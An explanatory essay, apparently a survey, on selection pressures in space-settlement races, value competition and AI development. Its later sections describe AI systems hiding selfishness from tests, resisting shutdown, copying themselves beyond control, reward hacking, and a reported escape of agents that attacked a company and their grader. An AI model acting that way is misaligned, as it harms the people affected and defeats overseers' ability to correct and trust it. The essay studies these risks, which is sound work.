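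Stopping along the way can also help a group win the race. Sandberg considers two groups trying to reach a target 200 light-years away. One heads straight there at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The other can travel at only 55% of the speed of light at first, but it gathers resources from nearby stars before speeding to the target and arrives after 214 years. On the longest journeys, the expansion of space gradually slows a probe down. A probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to regain its original speed. Serious competitors would probably make more stops than Armstrong and Sandberg's minimum, though they might need only tens of stops, not thousands, to cross intergalactic space.

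### Patience, defence and drifting goals

Hanson largely accepted Shulman's argument. He agreed that whoever controlled a large part of the early front could end up with a large part of the unburned resources, provided they first competed as hard as everyone else. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

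The founders would need to be patient only until they had written the instructions, but those instructions would also have to specify when to stop racing. Shulman gave the example of a Locust colony that has fallen behind and dismantles a whole solar system for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up. A Eudaimonian colony should refuse this gamble unless winning would gain it more than ten trillion systems, or about 40 Milky Ways by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of stars in our galaxy. With a rule like this, each colony could decide when to stop racing without orders from home. The Eudaimonians would first give up the gambles with the lowest odds, then give up more as empty galaxies ran out.

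A reader of Shulman's essay raised a more serious problem. If settled systems were hard to defend, the Eudaimonians might have to put all their resources into weapons to keep them. Hanson's frontier essay gives one reason to doubt this, since invaders have to carry their forces between stars. Sandberg adds that defenders who can turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy their own resources, leaving an invader worse off than if it had stayed at home. This threat would deter Locusts who want the resources, but not an attacker who wants the defenders gone.

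Defence could still affect when the Eudaimonians use their resources. Shulman accepted that the need for defence might spoil plans to extract energy slowly over trillions of years, and suggested that colonists could use their resources quickly instead. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic argue that the energy needed for a given amount of computation is proportional to temperature, so energy saved until the universe has cooled could support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. If they are right, Eudaimonians who held half of all resources but had to use them early would lose nearly all the computation, and so perhaps nearly all the lives, that waiting would have allowed.

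Goals can change without copying errors. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites two earlier warnings about machines that copy themselves. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1980 that a program clever enough to run such a probe might "go into business for itself", and Chyba suggested in 2005 that probes might evolve to prey on one another. Error-correcting codes can keep a sentence about good lives intact for a billion years, but they can't guarantee that the mind reading it will interpret it as its writers did. If the mind learns during the journey, the part that learns has to be able to change. Selection could also begin after arrival, in a settled system full of people who can copy themselves and compete, and lead to the economy of poor ems. The Eudaimonians would therefore need rules for their colonies as well as a plan for their probes.

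The same reader asked whether the probes might suffer. If every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving, the suffering could be terrible. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for 99% of the speed of light, about 160 billion probes would never found a colony. Shulman replied that probes are mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing. Even all 165 billion probes, at 5 kilograms each, would have only about 2.5 trillionths of the mass of Mercury, the planet that would be taken apart to power the launch. Most of the computing, and probably most of the experience, would happen after settlement. The reader agreed that the outlook was better than he had thought. But it still depends on how many probes the competitors launch, and a close race gives them a reason to launch more.

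### How much racing would waste

In a 2026 online discussion, Wei Dai, who has long written on these subjects, argued that a race would burn a great deal of resources. Another participant thought that competitors could send enormous numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed using a very small fraction of their resources, and would gain little by burning more. Wei Dai replied with a passage from a language model that matched his own understanding. According to the passage, each small increase in speed near that of light takes exponentially more energy, so colonists would have to turn almost all nearby matter into propulsion.

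The standard formula supports only part of this. An object's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This gives:

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of mc² | Years behind light after 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 11,100 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 10 |

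The energy needed to travel faster rises without limit as a spacecraft approaches the speed of light, but not exponentially. Near light speed, each extra nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, takes only about three times as much energy and cuts the spacecraft's delay behind a light signal to a tenth.

Braking is harder, because a probe has to carry the fuel. By Sandberg's calculations, a probe with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to stop from 87% of the speed of light, and 19.9 times to stop from 99.5%. The requirement grows much faster with weaker engines. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 99% of the speed of light takes a 3.2-kilogram antimatter probe. A fusion probe would need more than a trillion kilograms, and a fission probe would need more mass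 than Jupiter.

With suitable engines, the total energy needed is small. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that sending 40 antimatter probes to every reachable galaxy at 99% of light speed would take about 2.3 hours of the Sun's output. Slower fusion probes would take six hours of output, which gave the paper its title. Even on the cautious assumption that each replicator weighs 500 tons, the worst case is 11,400 years of output, about a millionth of what the Sun will emit over its ten-billion-year lifetime.

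The argument still holds despite these diminishing returns, because arriving a day early wins a system as surely as arriving a century early. Two equal rivals would keep adding speed until they reached a physical limit. Sandberg calculates that collisions with gas between the stars would heat a one-metre iron cube to its melting point at 99.7% of the speed of light, though a long, thin probe could go faster. At the limit, neither side gains from putting more energy into each probe, but each can still send more probes in the hope that one gets through first. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets and says they could in principle use up any amount of resources.

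Wei Dai made the same point with a simple game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gives up an amount c of what it owns, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they spent. Player A ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

At equilibrium, each player uses up 0.25 of a galaxy in the race, half of what it had, and finishes with 0.75. Without the race, each would have finished with a whole galaxy, so the race destroys a quarter of the total. More competitors destroy a larger share. If ten players split the first galaxy equally, each uses up 0.09 of its 0.1, and together they destroy 45% of the two galaxies.

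Both players in this game value what they keep, but a true Locust would spend its entire half-galaxy on the race. Against a Locust, a Eudaimonian does best by spending about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it with 0.59. Spending everything would leave it with only 0.5. Shulman's Eudaimonians do best by matching the Locusts' speed, which takes very few resources, and giving up some territory when the contest becomes a lottery in which spending more raises the chance of winning.

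The game assumes that using more resources always wins a larger share, and that players can use up half a galaxy before the race is over. The second assumption is doubtful. A probe travelling 10 billion light-years at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 100 million years after light would. If we ignore the expansion of space, anyone who launches more than 100 million years later cannot overtake it. A star like the Sun emits about 1% of its lifetime's light in that period, so competitors who relied on starlight could waste only about 1% of that lifetime supply on the race. Wei Dai suggested that they might turn matter into energy instead, for example with small black holes. He also thought that colonies along the way would keep finding new targets. Sandberg also assumes that mature civilisations could convert matter, so published work does not rule this out.

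Sandberg concludes that using resources for speed would not waste a significant share of them, but that settlement could still cause massive losses if competitors failed to agree on rules. Another participant in the 2026 discussion, who had spent time on the question, estimated a chance of about 30% that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources. He noted that Hanson's papers are compatible with losing less than a millionth of those resources.

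### What would be left for good lives

The shares below follow from the different assumptions. In the last three rows, one of two equally strong civilisations is Eudaimonian.

| Assumptions | Share available for good lives |
|---|---|
| Hanson's 1998 model, if everyone behind the front keeps chasing it | Close to none, though much slow-growing matter lies unused |
| Hanson's 2008 essay, if some colonists stay put | Anything from almost none to almost all of the regions behind the front, depending on who stays |
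| Shulman's reply, with negligible waste | About 50% |
| Wei Dai's game, if both sides value what they keep | 37.5% |
| The same game against a Locust that spends everything | About 29% |

In Shulman's case, Eudaimonians who launched a tenth of the early probes would get about a tenth of the galaxies, however well they copied the Locusts afterwards. Events before the first launches may therefore matter more than small differences in efficiency during the race.

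Those early years are also the last good chance to agree on rules. Hanson explains that while the region around Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced latecomers can overtake colonists who break an agreement. As growth there slows and the front moves away, threats and rewards from the centre become less effective. An agreement to divide distant galaxies or limit the number of probes would have to be in place before then, with some way to make the probes comply once they were out of reach.

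## Values that compete by spreading

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts by postponing good lives until the competition is over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks altruists could do much the same in any long competition. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he considers which values will shape the distant future. The replicators here are values, which people pass on by raising children who share them, persuading others or building machines that act on them. Values also gain influence when the people who hold them grow richer or more powerful.

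Christiano's median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present. He rejects the common view that competition will eliminate empathy unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to stop it.

### Competing first and giving later

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both first need to survive, acquire resources and defend them. Christiano points out that the altruist would put off creating happy people and first gather resources just as hard as his rival, or work with others to stop the rival's expansion. If both plan equally well, they behave alike during the competition, so selection favors neither.

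History doesn't look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. An animal with strong drives to eat and mate will multiply without planning to, whereas an animal that wanted something else would have to realise that multiplying would help it get that. He sees the same pattern in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

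The other reason is that people are bad at copying their values. Children form their own views, and a charitable foundation must hire staff to grow, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the people available to hire. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could change this by letting people choose their successors' values directly. If those successors could also plan far ahead, he would not expect selection to favour some values over others.

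Selection would still favour patience. Patient investors save more and eventually own more. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it, and people who care how government looks in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. Christiano concludes that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential values in a thousand years will be those of people who now care what happens then.

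Suppose all investments return 5% a year. Impatient investors spend 4% of their wealth each year, so it grows at 1%, while patient investors spend 1%, so theirs grows at 4%. If the patient investors start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 153 years and 99% after about 306. This assumes that their heirs keep the same habits and that nobody taxes or seizes the money.

On this argument, people's wishes for their own near future, which make up most of what they want today, will eventually have little influence. Their wishes for the long run will matter more, and Christiano finds those fairly encouraging. He thinks people tend to give public-spirited answers when they think about the far future, rarely want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, and mostly want their views to improve with reflection. If people bargained successfully, he would expect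 the result to be perhaps 10 times worse than a future shaped by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

He also thinks altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Self-interest gives people little reason to create large populations or to make sure new minds are happy. So most resources might go to automation that feels nothing, or to minds that "crave survival but experience no joy". For the altruists' 1% to produce more than half of all value, it must produce over 99 times as much per unit of resources as the rest. That is possible if the other 99% supports hardly any experience, but not if it supports a fair amount of happiness as a by-product. If the other 99% contains enough suffering, the altruists' share can't make the total positive.

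### Patient people with terrible values

Neil Crawford objects in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024) that some of the people who care most about the future want terrible things. He wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. He calls people who care strongly about the long run "longtermists" and everyone else "shorttermists". "Aligned" longtermists roughly share Christiano's values. Fanatics, such as Nazis and Maoists, also have a vision of how the world should be, but Christiano would hate to live in it.

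Crawford models these groups with the replicator equation, using a group's "propagation rate" as its fitness. He starts with a world without fanatics, in which aligned longtermists are initially 1% of the population. If their propagation rate is 1.5 and the shorttermists' is 1, the longtermists grow to 11% after 5 units of time and 60% after 10. The unit could be a year or a decade, depending on how quickly you think values spread.

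Crawford says the aligned group would reach 5% in 7 years if its rate were only 10% above the shorttermists'. His equation gives about 16.5 years, with the group at only 2% after 7. To reach 5% in 7 years, the group would need a rate about 24% above the shorttermists'. The mistake doesn't weaken his criticism of Christiano, because it made the favourable case look faster than it is.

He also offers a proof that a group whose rate always exceeds the other's will approach 100% of the population. This is true if the advantage is constant, but an advantage that never reaches zero can still shrink too quickly for the group to get there. This could happen, for example, if the easiest converts join first. If the 10% advantage halved every 7 years, the aligned group would level off at about 2.7%.

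Crawford then adds one group of fanatics, who start at 0.2% and have a rate of 1.8. The aligned group still starts at 1% with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The equation gives these shares:

| Time | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
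| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

The fanatics, who will eventually replace the aligned longtermists, overtake them at about time 5.4, when each group has 11% of the population. The aligned group's share keeps growing for another three units of time, though more slowly than the fanatics' share. It peaks just above 20% at about time 8.4, when the fanatics have raised the population's average rate to 1.5.

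The fanatics win because their values spread faster, not because they are more patient, since both groups care about the distant future. If aligned longtermists could copy whatever made the fanatics successful, as Christiano's argument suggests, both groups' values would spread at the same rate and the starting ratio of 5 to 1 would never change. The aligned group would end up with 83% of the population and the fanatics with 17%. Christiano and Crawford therefore disagree largely about whether people with good values can use every method that works for people with bad ones.

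### What the model assumes

Crawford chose the rates as an illustration and did not estimate them from data. He admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than aligned longtermists forever, but thinks aligned longtermists are just as unlikely to always spread faster than every fanatical group.

Changing the rates over time can reverse the result. In an appendix, Crawford imagines ten fanatical groups that each start with 9.5% of the population, while aligned longtermists start with 5% and spread at a steady rate of 1.5. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine have a rate of 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the aligned longtermists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, in which every fanatical group has one turn. By the end of the first cycle, the aligned longtermists have about 95% of the population.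 A group's success depends on its average rate over the whole period, so a movement that grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards may not last.

The model also excludes "lock-in", in which a group makes its values permanent, perhaps using powerful AI. Lock-in could save the aligned longtermists if they managed it in time. In the three-group example, they outnumber the fanatics only until time 5.4, and until then they make up at most 11% of the population. If the fanatics started a hundred times rarer, at 0.002%, the aligned group would reach 82% at about time 14 and keep its lead until about time 21, but the fanatics would still win eventually. A head start only gives the aligned group more time to lock in its values, and Crawford doubts that it would be the first group to do so.

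He considers whether aligned longtermists might spread faster than fanatics because their ideas are naturally appealing and they tend to be closer to the forefront of technology. He answers that fanaticism has often spread rapidly in frightened and unstable societies, where people want simple answers and a strong group identity, and that fanatics can learn to use new technology too. A group's influence also depends on more than its size, since some people have much more influence than others. Aligned longtermists may reason better and be more willing to cooperate, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence their critics.

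Crawford thinks that even without fanatics, the people who care most about the future might not control it. Careful altruists know how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how likely they are to be wrong about ethics, so they hesitate to do anything drastic, while a politician with short-term aims may not. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. This is a weaker objection to Christiano's claim about selection. A short-sighted decision can have effects that last for centuries, but it spreads the values behind it only if it also gives more power to people who share them.

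Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. His model supports this conclusion better than it would support a prediction that fanatics will win.

### How much patience helps

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about how to reduce suffering, agrees with Christiano that altruists who plan far ahead may stay competitive, so selection might never eliminate altruism entirely. But he expects altruism to remain a minority value, because corporations and states plan strategically too. Much of today's altruism comes from emotions that evolved for other reasons, and he thinks competition may remove those emotions. He expects reciprocity between powerful agents to last, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless would survive.

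He is more sceptical about patience. He can see why patient investors do better, but not how thinking about the next million years would help anyone take political influence away from corporations and rich people. If AI becomes the main source of power, rich egoists will invest in AI companies too. And an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care what happens millions of years from now.

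The investment example shows why Tomasik and Christiano could both be partly right. An investor who spends 4% of their wealth a year quickly loses ground to one who spends 1%. But if egoists spent only 0.1% and altruists spent nothing, altruists who started with 1% of all wealth would need about 4,600 years to own half. Selection for patience quickly shrinks the share of wealth held by people who consume most of their income, but it has little effect on institutions that already reinvest almost everything until much more time has passed. Over a few centuries, Tomasik's guess that the balance between egoists and altruists will resemble the one among today's elites seems more plausible than a takeover by the most patient.

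A reader pointed out that Christiano's argument relied on unstated assumptions: humans would have to build far-sighted systems with stable values before much more evolution took place, and give them the altruistic values people still had at that point. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. He put the chance of people handling this well at between 50% and 90%.

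The same reader asked whether such systems could survive competition with cruder ones. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could probably win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader replied that the stable systems humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive until their long-run advantage mattered, unless one of them faced no competitors at all.

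### Patience about copies and patience about welfare

Patience is a willingness to give up something now for more of it later, and people can be patient about anything. A pure replicator is as patient as an agent can be, because it reinvests everything. If selection favours patience, it favours pure replicators at least as much as altruists.

Altruists also have to stop saving at some point, or nobody benefits. Suppose altruists and pure replicators each hold half of all resources and grow equally fast, until the altruists start spending 10% of theirs on good lives that produce no extra copies. If growth is proportional to the resources left for copying, the altruists' share falls from 50% to 1% in about 46 generations. Waiting another thousand generations before spending would only delay this decline. As long as their resources are growing and competition continues, perfectly patient altruists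 always have a reason to wait a little longer.

Giving later therefore works only if the competition ends or if settled owners can keep what they have. The expansion of the universe limits Shulman's race for distant galaxies. On a crowded planet or in a settled star system, an agreement would have to limit the competition, or owners would have to be able to defend their holdings with few resources.

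In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that altruists could make such an agreement with some rivals but not others. He compares a utilitarian with a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. They can compete in exactly the same way until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. Both would prefer not to waste resources on fighting, so they have a reason to make a deal. A locust that values growth and consumption for their own sake has no such reason, because it wants what the others regard as waste. Carlsmith leaves open whether we should expect agents like that.

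Altruists may also care about what happens during the competition. If the most efficient method involves lying, exploitation or a great deal of suffering, an altruist may refuse to use it, while a pure replicator would use it anyway. But a utilitarian could accept the suffering for the sake of a much better future. That utilitarian would treat minds no better than a pure replicator does until the competition ended, and most of the minds that ever exist might live before then.

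Values can also drift. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't care what their successors value can save the resources that others spend on preventing drift. Among pure replicators, selection does much to limit drift. If 1% of them lost interest in copying each generation and their lines then grew 10% more slowly, such lines would level off at about 10% of the population. Selection doesn't limit drift in this way among altruists who are still competing and not yet giving, because a successor who has stopped caring about welfare competes just as well as one who hasn't, and behaves no differently until the time comes to give. With the same 1% drift, only half of the successors would still be altruists after 69 generations.

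## Selection among AI systems

Unlike emulated minds and interstellar probes, AI systems already exist, and companies choose which of them to copy, change or withdraw. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave the first full argument that these choices amount to natural selection and will tend to make the most influential systems selfish. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. An AI that takes over someone's job and leaves them unemployed often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person.

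Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers adapt earlier versions, and even a system trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Some systems spread faster than others because customers prefer them or rivals imitate them. He compares this to Microsoft giving up Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, which spread Chrome's design to a competitor.

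### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals along with rules about how to pursue them. One company's rule is "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous company's is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. Even if it rarely does so, it should do better overall. Similarly, a system so entangled in a company's operations that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

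The extra options help only if they bring in more money than is lost to fines, lawsuits and departing customers. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where customers can measure results but can't see how they were achieved.

He also argues that competition can force people to accept risks they would rather avoid. Suppose a country at war thinks giving its weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If its enemy has already given its own weapons that autonomy, and refusing would mean certain defeat, the country's leaders may take the risk. In his view, the history of AI shows a milder version of this. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which a system learns from data or practice, because it performed better, even though they don't fully understand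 what such a system has learned.

Hendrycks expects that if AI systems could edit their own values, those that valued their own fitness above everything else would outcompete the others. He calls this "fitness convergence", and its end point is a population of pure replicators. But Christiano's point about far-sighted altruists also applies here. A system with some other final goal could compete just as hard, so selection would not have to change that goal.

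Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of altruism would protect people. AI systems might exchange favours with one another, but people would eventually have little to offer them, much as ravens have little to offer us. Selection can favour helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the loss to the helper. Hendrycks reverses this condition, but the correct version supports his argument because people and AI systems are hardly related. Group selection could make matters worse if AI-only groups did better than mixed ones.

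### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards because he assumes each will sometimes fail. Developers could train an AI to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions before the agent takes them. Researchers could also examine a system's internal workings for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

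He thinks a coalition of AI systems and people might be the best defence against a single selfish AI. He calls it a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others together, and it would be catastrophic if its AI members turned against the people. He also wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aircraft, and to cooperate internationally to reduce the pressure to compete. He advises against giving AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems survive.

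### Breeding and wild evolution

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet these conditions, yet breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, often by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping them from reproducing. Some variants leave more offspring than others in both wild and domestic populations, but people decide which variants do so in domestic ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

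By their test, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AI systems meet this test because developers decide which models to train, copy, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI trained it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself. A model's behaviour also comes largely from training that its developers can repeat or change, so they can try to remove a bad trait from the next version, whereas a wild animal inherits its parents' genes. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous if people select for harmful traits. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently.

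Boudry and Friederich add that AI lineages are tangled, since developers borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. They think natural selection affects such a population less than one that changes in small steps from parent to offspring. This point is weaker, because bacteria also pass genes to one another, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

Hendrycks had anticipated the breeding objection in an appendix. He argues that people who are nominally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection. A developer who refuses to build a selfish but profitable system may only lose business to one who agrees. On this view, whether AI developers resemble dog breeders depends on how free they are to reject a profitable trait.

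Other industries show that competition can reward safety. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and that Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. Boudry and Friederich credit these safety gains to regulation as well as customers' preferences, and admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and even its developers understand it poorly. They add that breeders bred plants and animals successfully for centuries without understanding genetics, though they occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

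Developers can select against crashes because crashes are easy to see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Darwin was explaining why natural selection can do more than a breeder, but the same limit applies to AI developers. If an AI behaves well whenever someone tests it, they can't select against what it would do at other times.

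### Traits that escape the breeder

Suppose a selfish type of system leaves 10% more copies per generation than an honest one because its results look better to customers, but tests remove 20% of the selfish type each generation. The ratio of selfish to honest systems then changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, per generation, and the selfish type dies out. If tests remove only 5%, the factor is 1.045, and the selfish type grows from 1% of the population to half in about 104 generations.

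Now suppose that in each generation tests catch 20% of the common kind of selfish system but only 5% of a rare kind, which starts as one in a thousand selfish systems. After about 40 generations the two kinds are equally common. By then the common kind has fallen to less than 1% of its original level relative to honest systems, and the testers, who find fewer selfish systems each generation, might think they had solved the problem.

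Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For natural selection to explain that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. The build-up would also be slow if developers controlled every generation. At one generation every six months, 104 generations would take 52 years, but they would take just over four days if systems made their own successors every hour. Hendrycks assumes that AI systems will largely build and modify one another when he predicts very fast evolution, with changes that could come hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

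Deception could also arise in a single round of training. Hendrycks describes an AI that exploited a flaw in its reward in a boat-racing game, scoring points by circling the same three targets and never finishing the race. Many researchers worry more about another route to selfishness, called instrumental convergence, in which an intelligent system protects itself because it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls the assumptions behind this argument contested. If either route is real, breeders could face selfish systems before selection among systems had contributed much.

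The debate resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

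Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect who is in control, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might. Boudry replies that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich had earlier described a chess program as having no idea of what it is or how it affects the world. Chess programs are therefore poor evidence about whether systems that plan and act outside a game would be hard to control.

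Another of their objections is that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published its weights (its internal parameters). Even if the developer selected for docility, later users might select for the ability to attack computers or evade filters. Boudry sees this as breeding by many people, some with bad intentions, and compares them to the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops. Different breeders might well pull AI systems in different directions, but this offers little protection if many want the same harmful trait, or if one bad breeder can do a great deal of damage.

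### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour AI systems that resisted being switched off if people stopped breeding them and the systems copied themselves without anyone's approval, competing for computing time and money. They describe such systems as having "gone feral". Selection would also require the copies to differ. An AI that could write software might introduce these differences itself, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that such systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed, without waiting for chance mutations.

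The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, has tested some of the skills an AI system would need to replicate on its own, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy on another machine. In controlled settings, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These tests measure the skills separately, and in the real world, owners notice unpaid bills and unfamiliar programs on their machines.

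To spread, a system has to leave more than one surviving copy on average, as a colony does at Hanson's frontier. Suppose copying takes four independent steps and a system succeeds at each 60% of the time. It then completes all four in about 13% of attempts, so if it makes ten attempts, it leaves about 1.3 copies on average and the population grows. If defenders delete a quarter of the new copies before they can make any of their own, the average falls to about 0.97 and the population eventually dies out. Near this threshold, a small improvement in either copying or policing determines whether there is a feral population.

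In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. This was a serious loss of control, but the agents were not feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense unless they also took control of their own copying. Their attempt to compromise the grading system looks more like the boat's pursuit of points than like an evolved drive to survive.

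Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to remove them would select for those hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But he predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and the defenders would have obedient AI systems to help them. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he regards that as a contest between an intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. His argument is reassuring only if the defenders' systems remain obedient and stay roughly as capable as the feral ones.

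A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs are still much friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI might likewise start out fairly docile, but how long it stayed docile would depend on how quickly it changed.

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that superintelligent systems would plan their own development rather than evolve blindly. That would give each system control over its successors, but if many such systems competed, those whose plans led to faster growth would still gain a larger share, as happens among carefully managed companies. Planning would end selection among the systems only if they agreed to limit it.

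Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that humans should keep complete, central control over the copying of AI systems. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for something easier to apply, a way to measure when a group of AI systems can evolve enough to need such controls.

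### Institutions that need people less

Selection could also work against people through the companies and governments that use AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do these things better, institutions that rely less on people may gain an advantage. People could then gradually lose influence, even if no AI tried to seize power. These changes could reinforce one another, since those with economic power influence politics and culture.

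This is close to Alexander's ascended economy, but it describes how an existing society might end up with one. The breeding objection is weaker here, because each decision can be deliberate. A manager replaces some staff to save money, and a minister automates an office to shorten queues, though neither wants people in general to lose influence.

One reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners live on savings and taxes, and they vote. Shareholders own companies they have never worked for. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the laws protecting votes and property also depend on institutions that would need people less. Oil-rich states suggest that people could either keep or lose power under such institutions. Many of their governments can fund themselves from oil and largely ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

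Another reply is that obedient AI advisers could warn people about what was happening and help them prevent it. Such advice would help voters and governments that could still act together, but it would help less if each company's adviser correctly told the company that keeping its human staff would only put it out of business.

Selection among whole states would probably be slow. Suppose one group of countries supports people who no longer contribute to growth, and as a result its economies grow at 2.7% a year while others grow at 3%. Its share of output would take about 3,000 years to fall from 99% to 1%, or about 390 years if both growth rates were ten times higher. Fast change is more likely to come from companies going bankrupt, governments copying one another's policies, or states conquering one another.

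### Whether competitors can hold back

Hendrycks's argument and *Gradual Disempowerment* both assume that competitors find it hard to give up an advantage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided some evidence for this in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made safety part of its public identity, but its caution now depended on its rivals, much as Hendrycks would predict.

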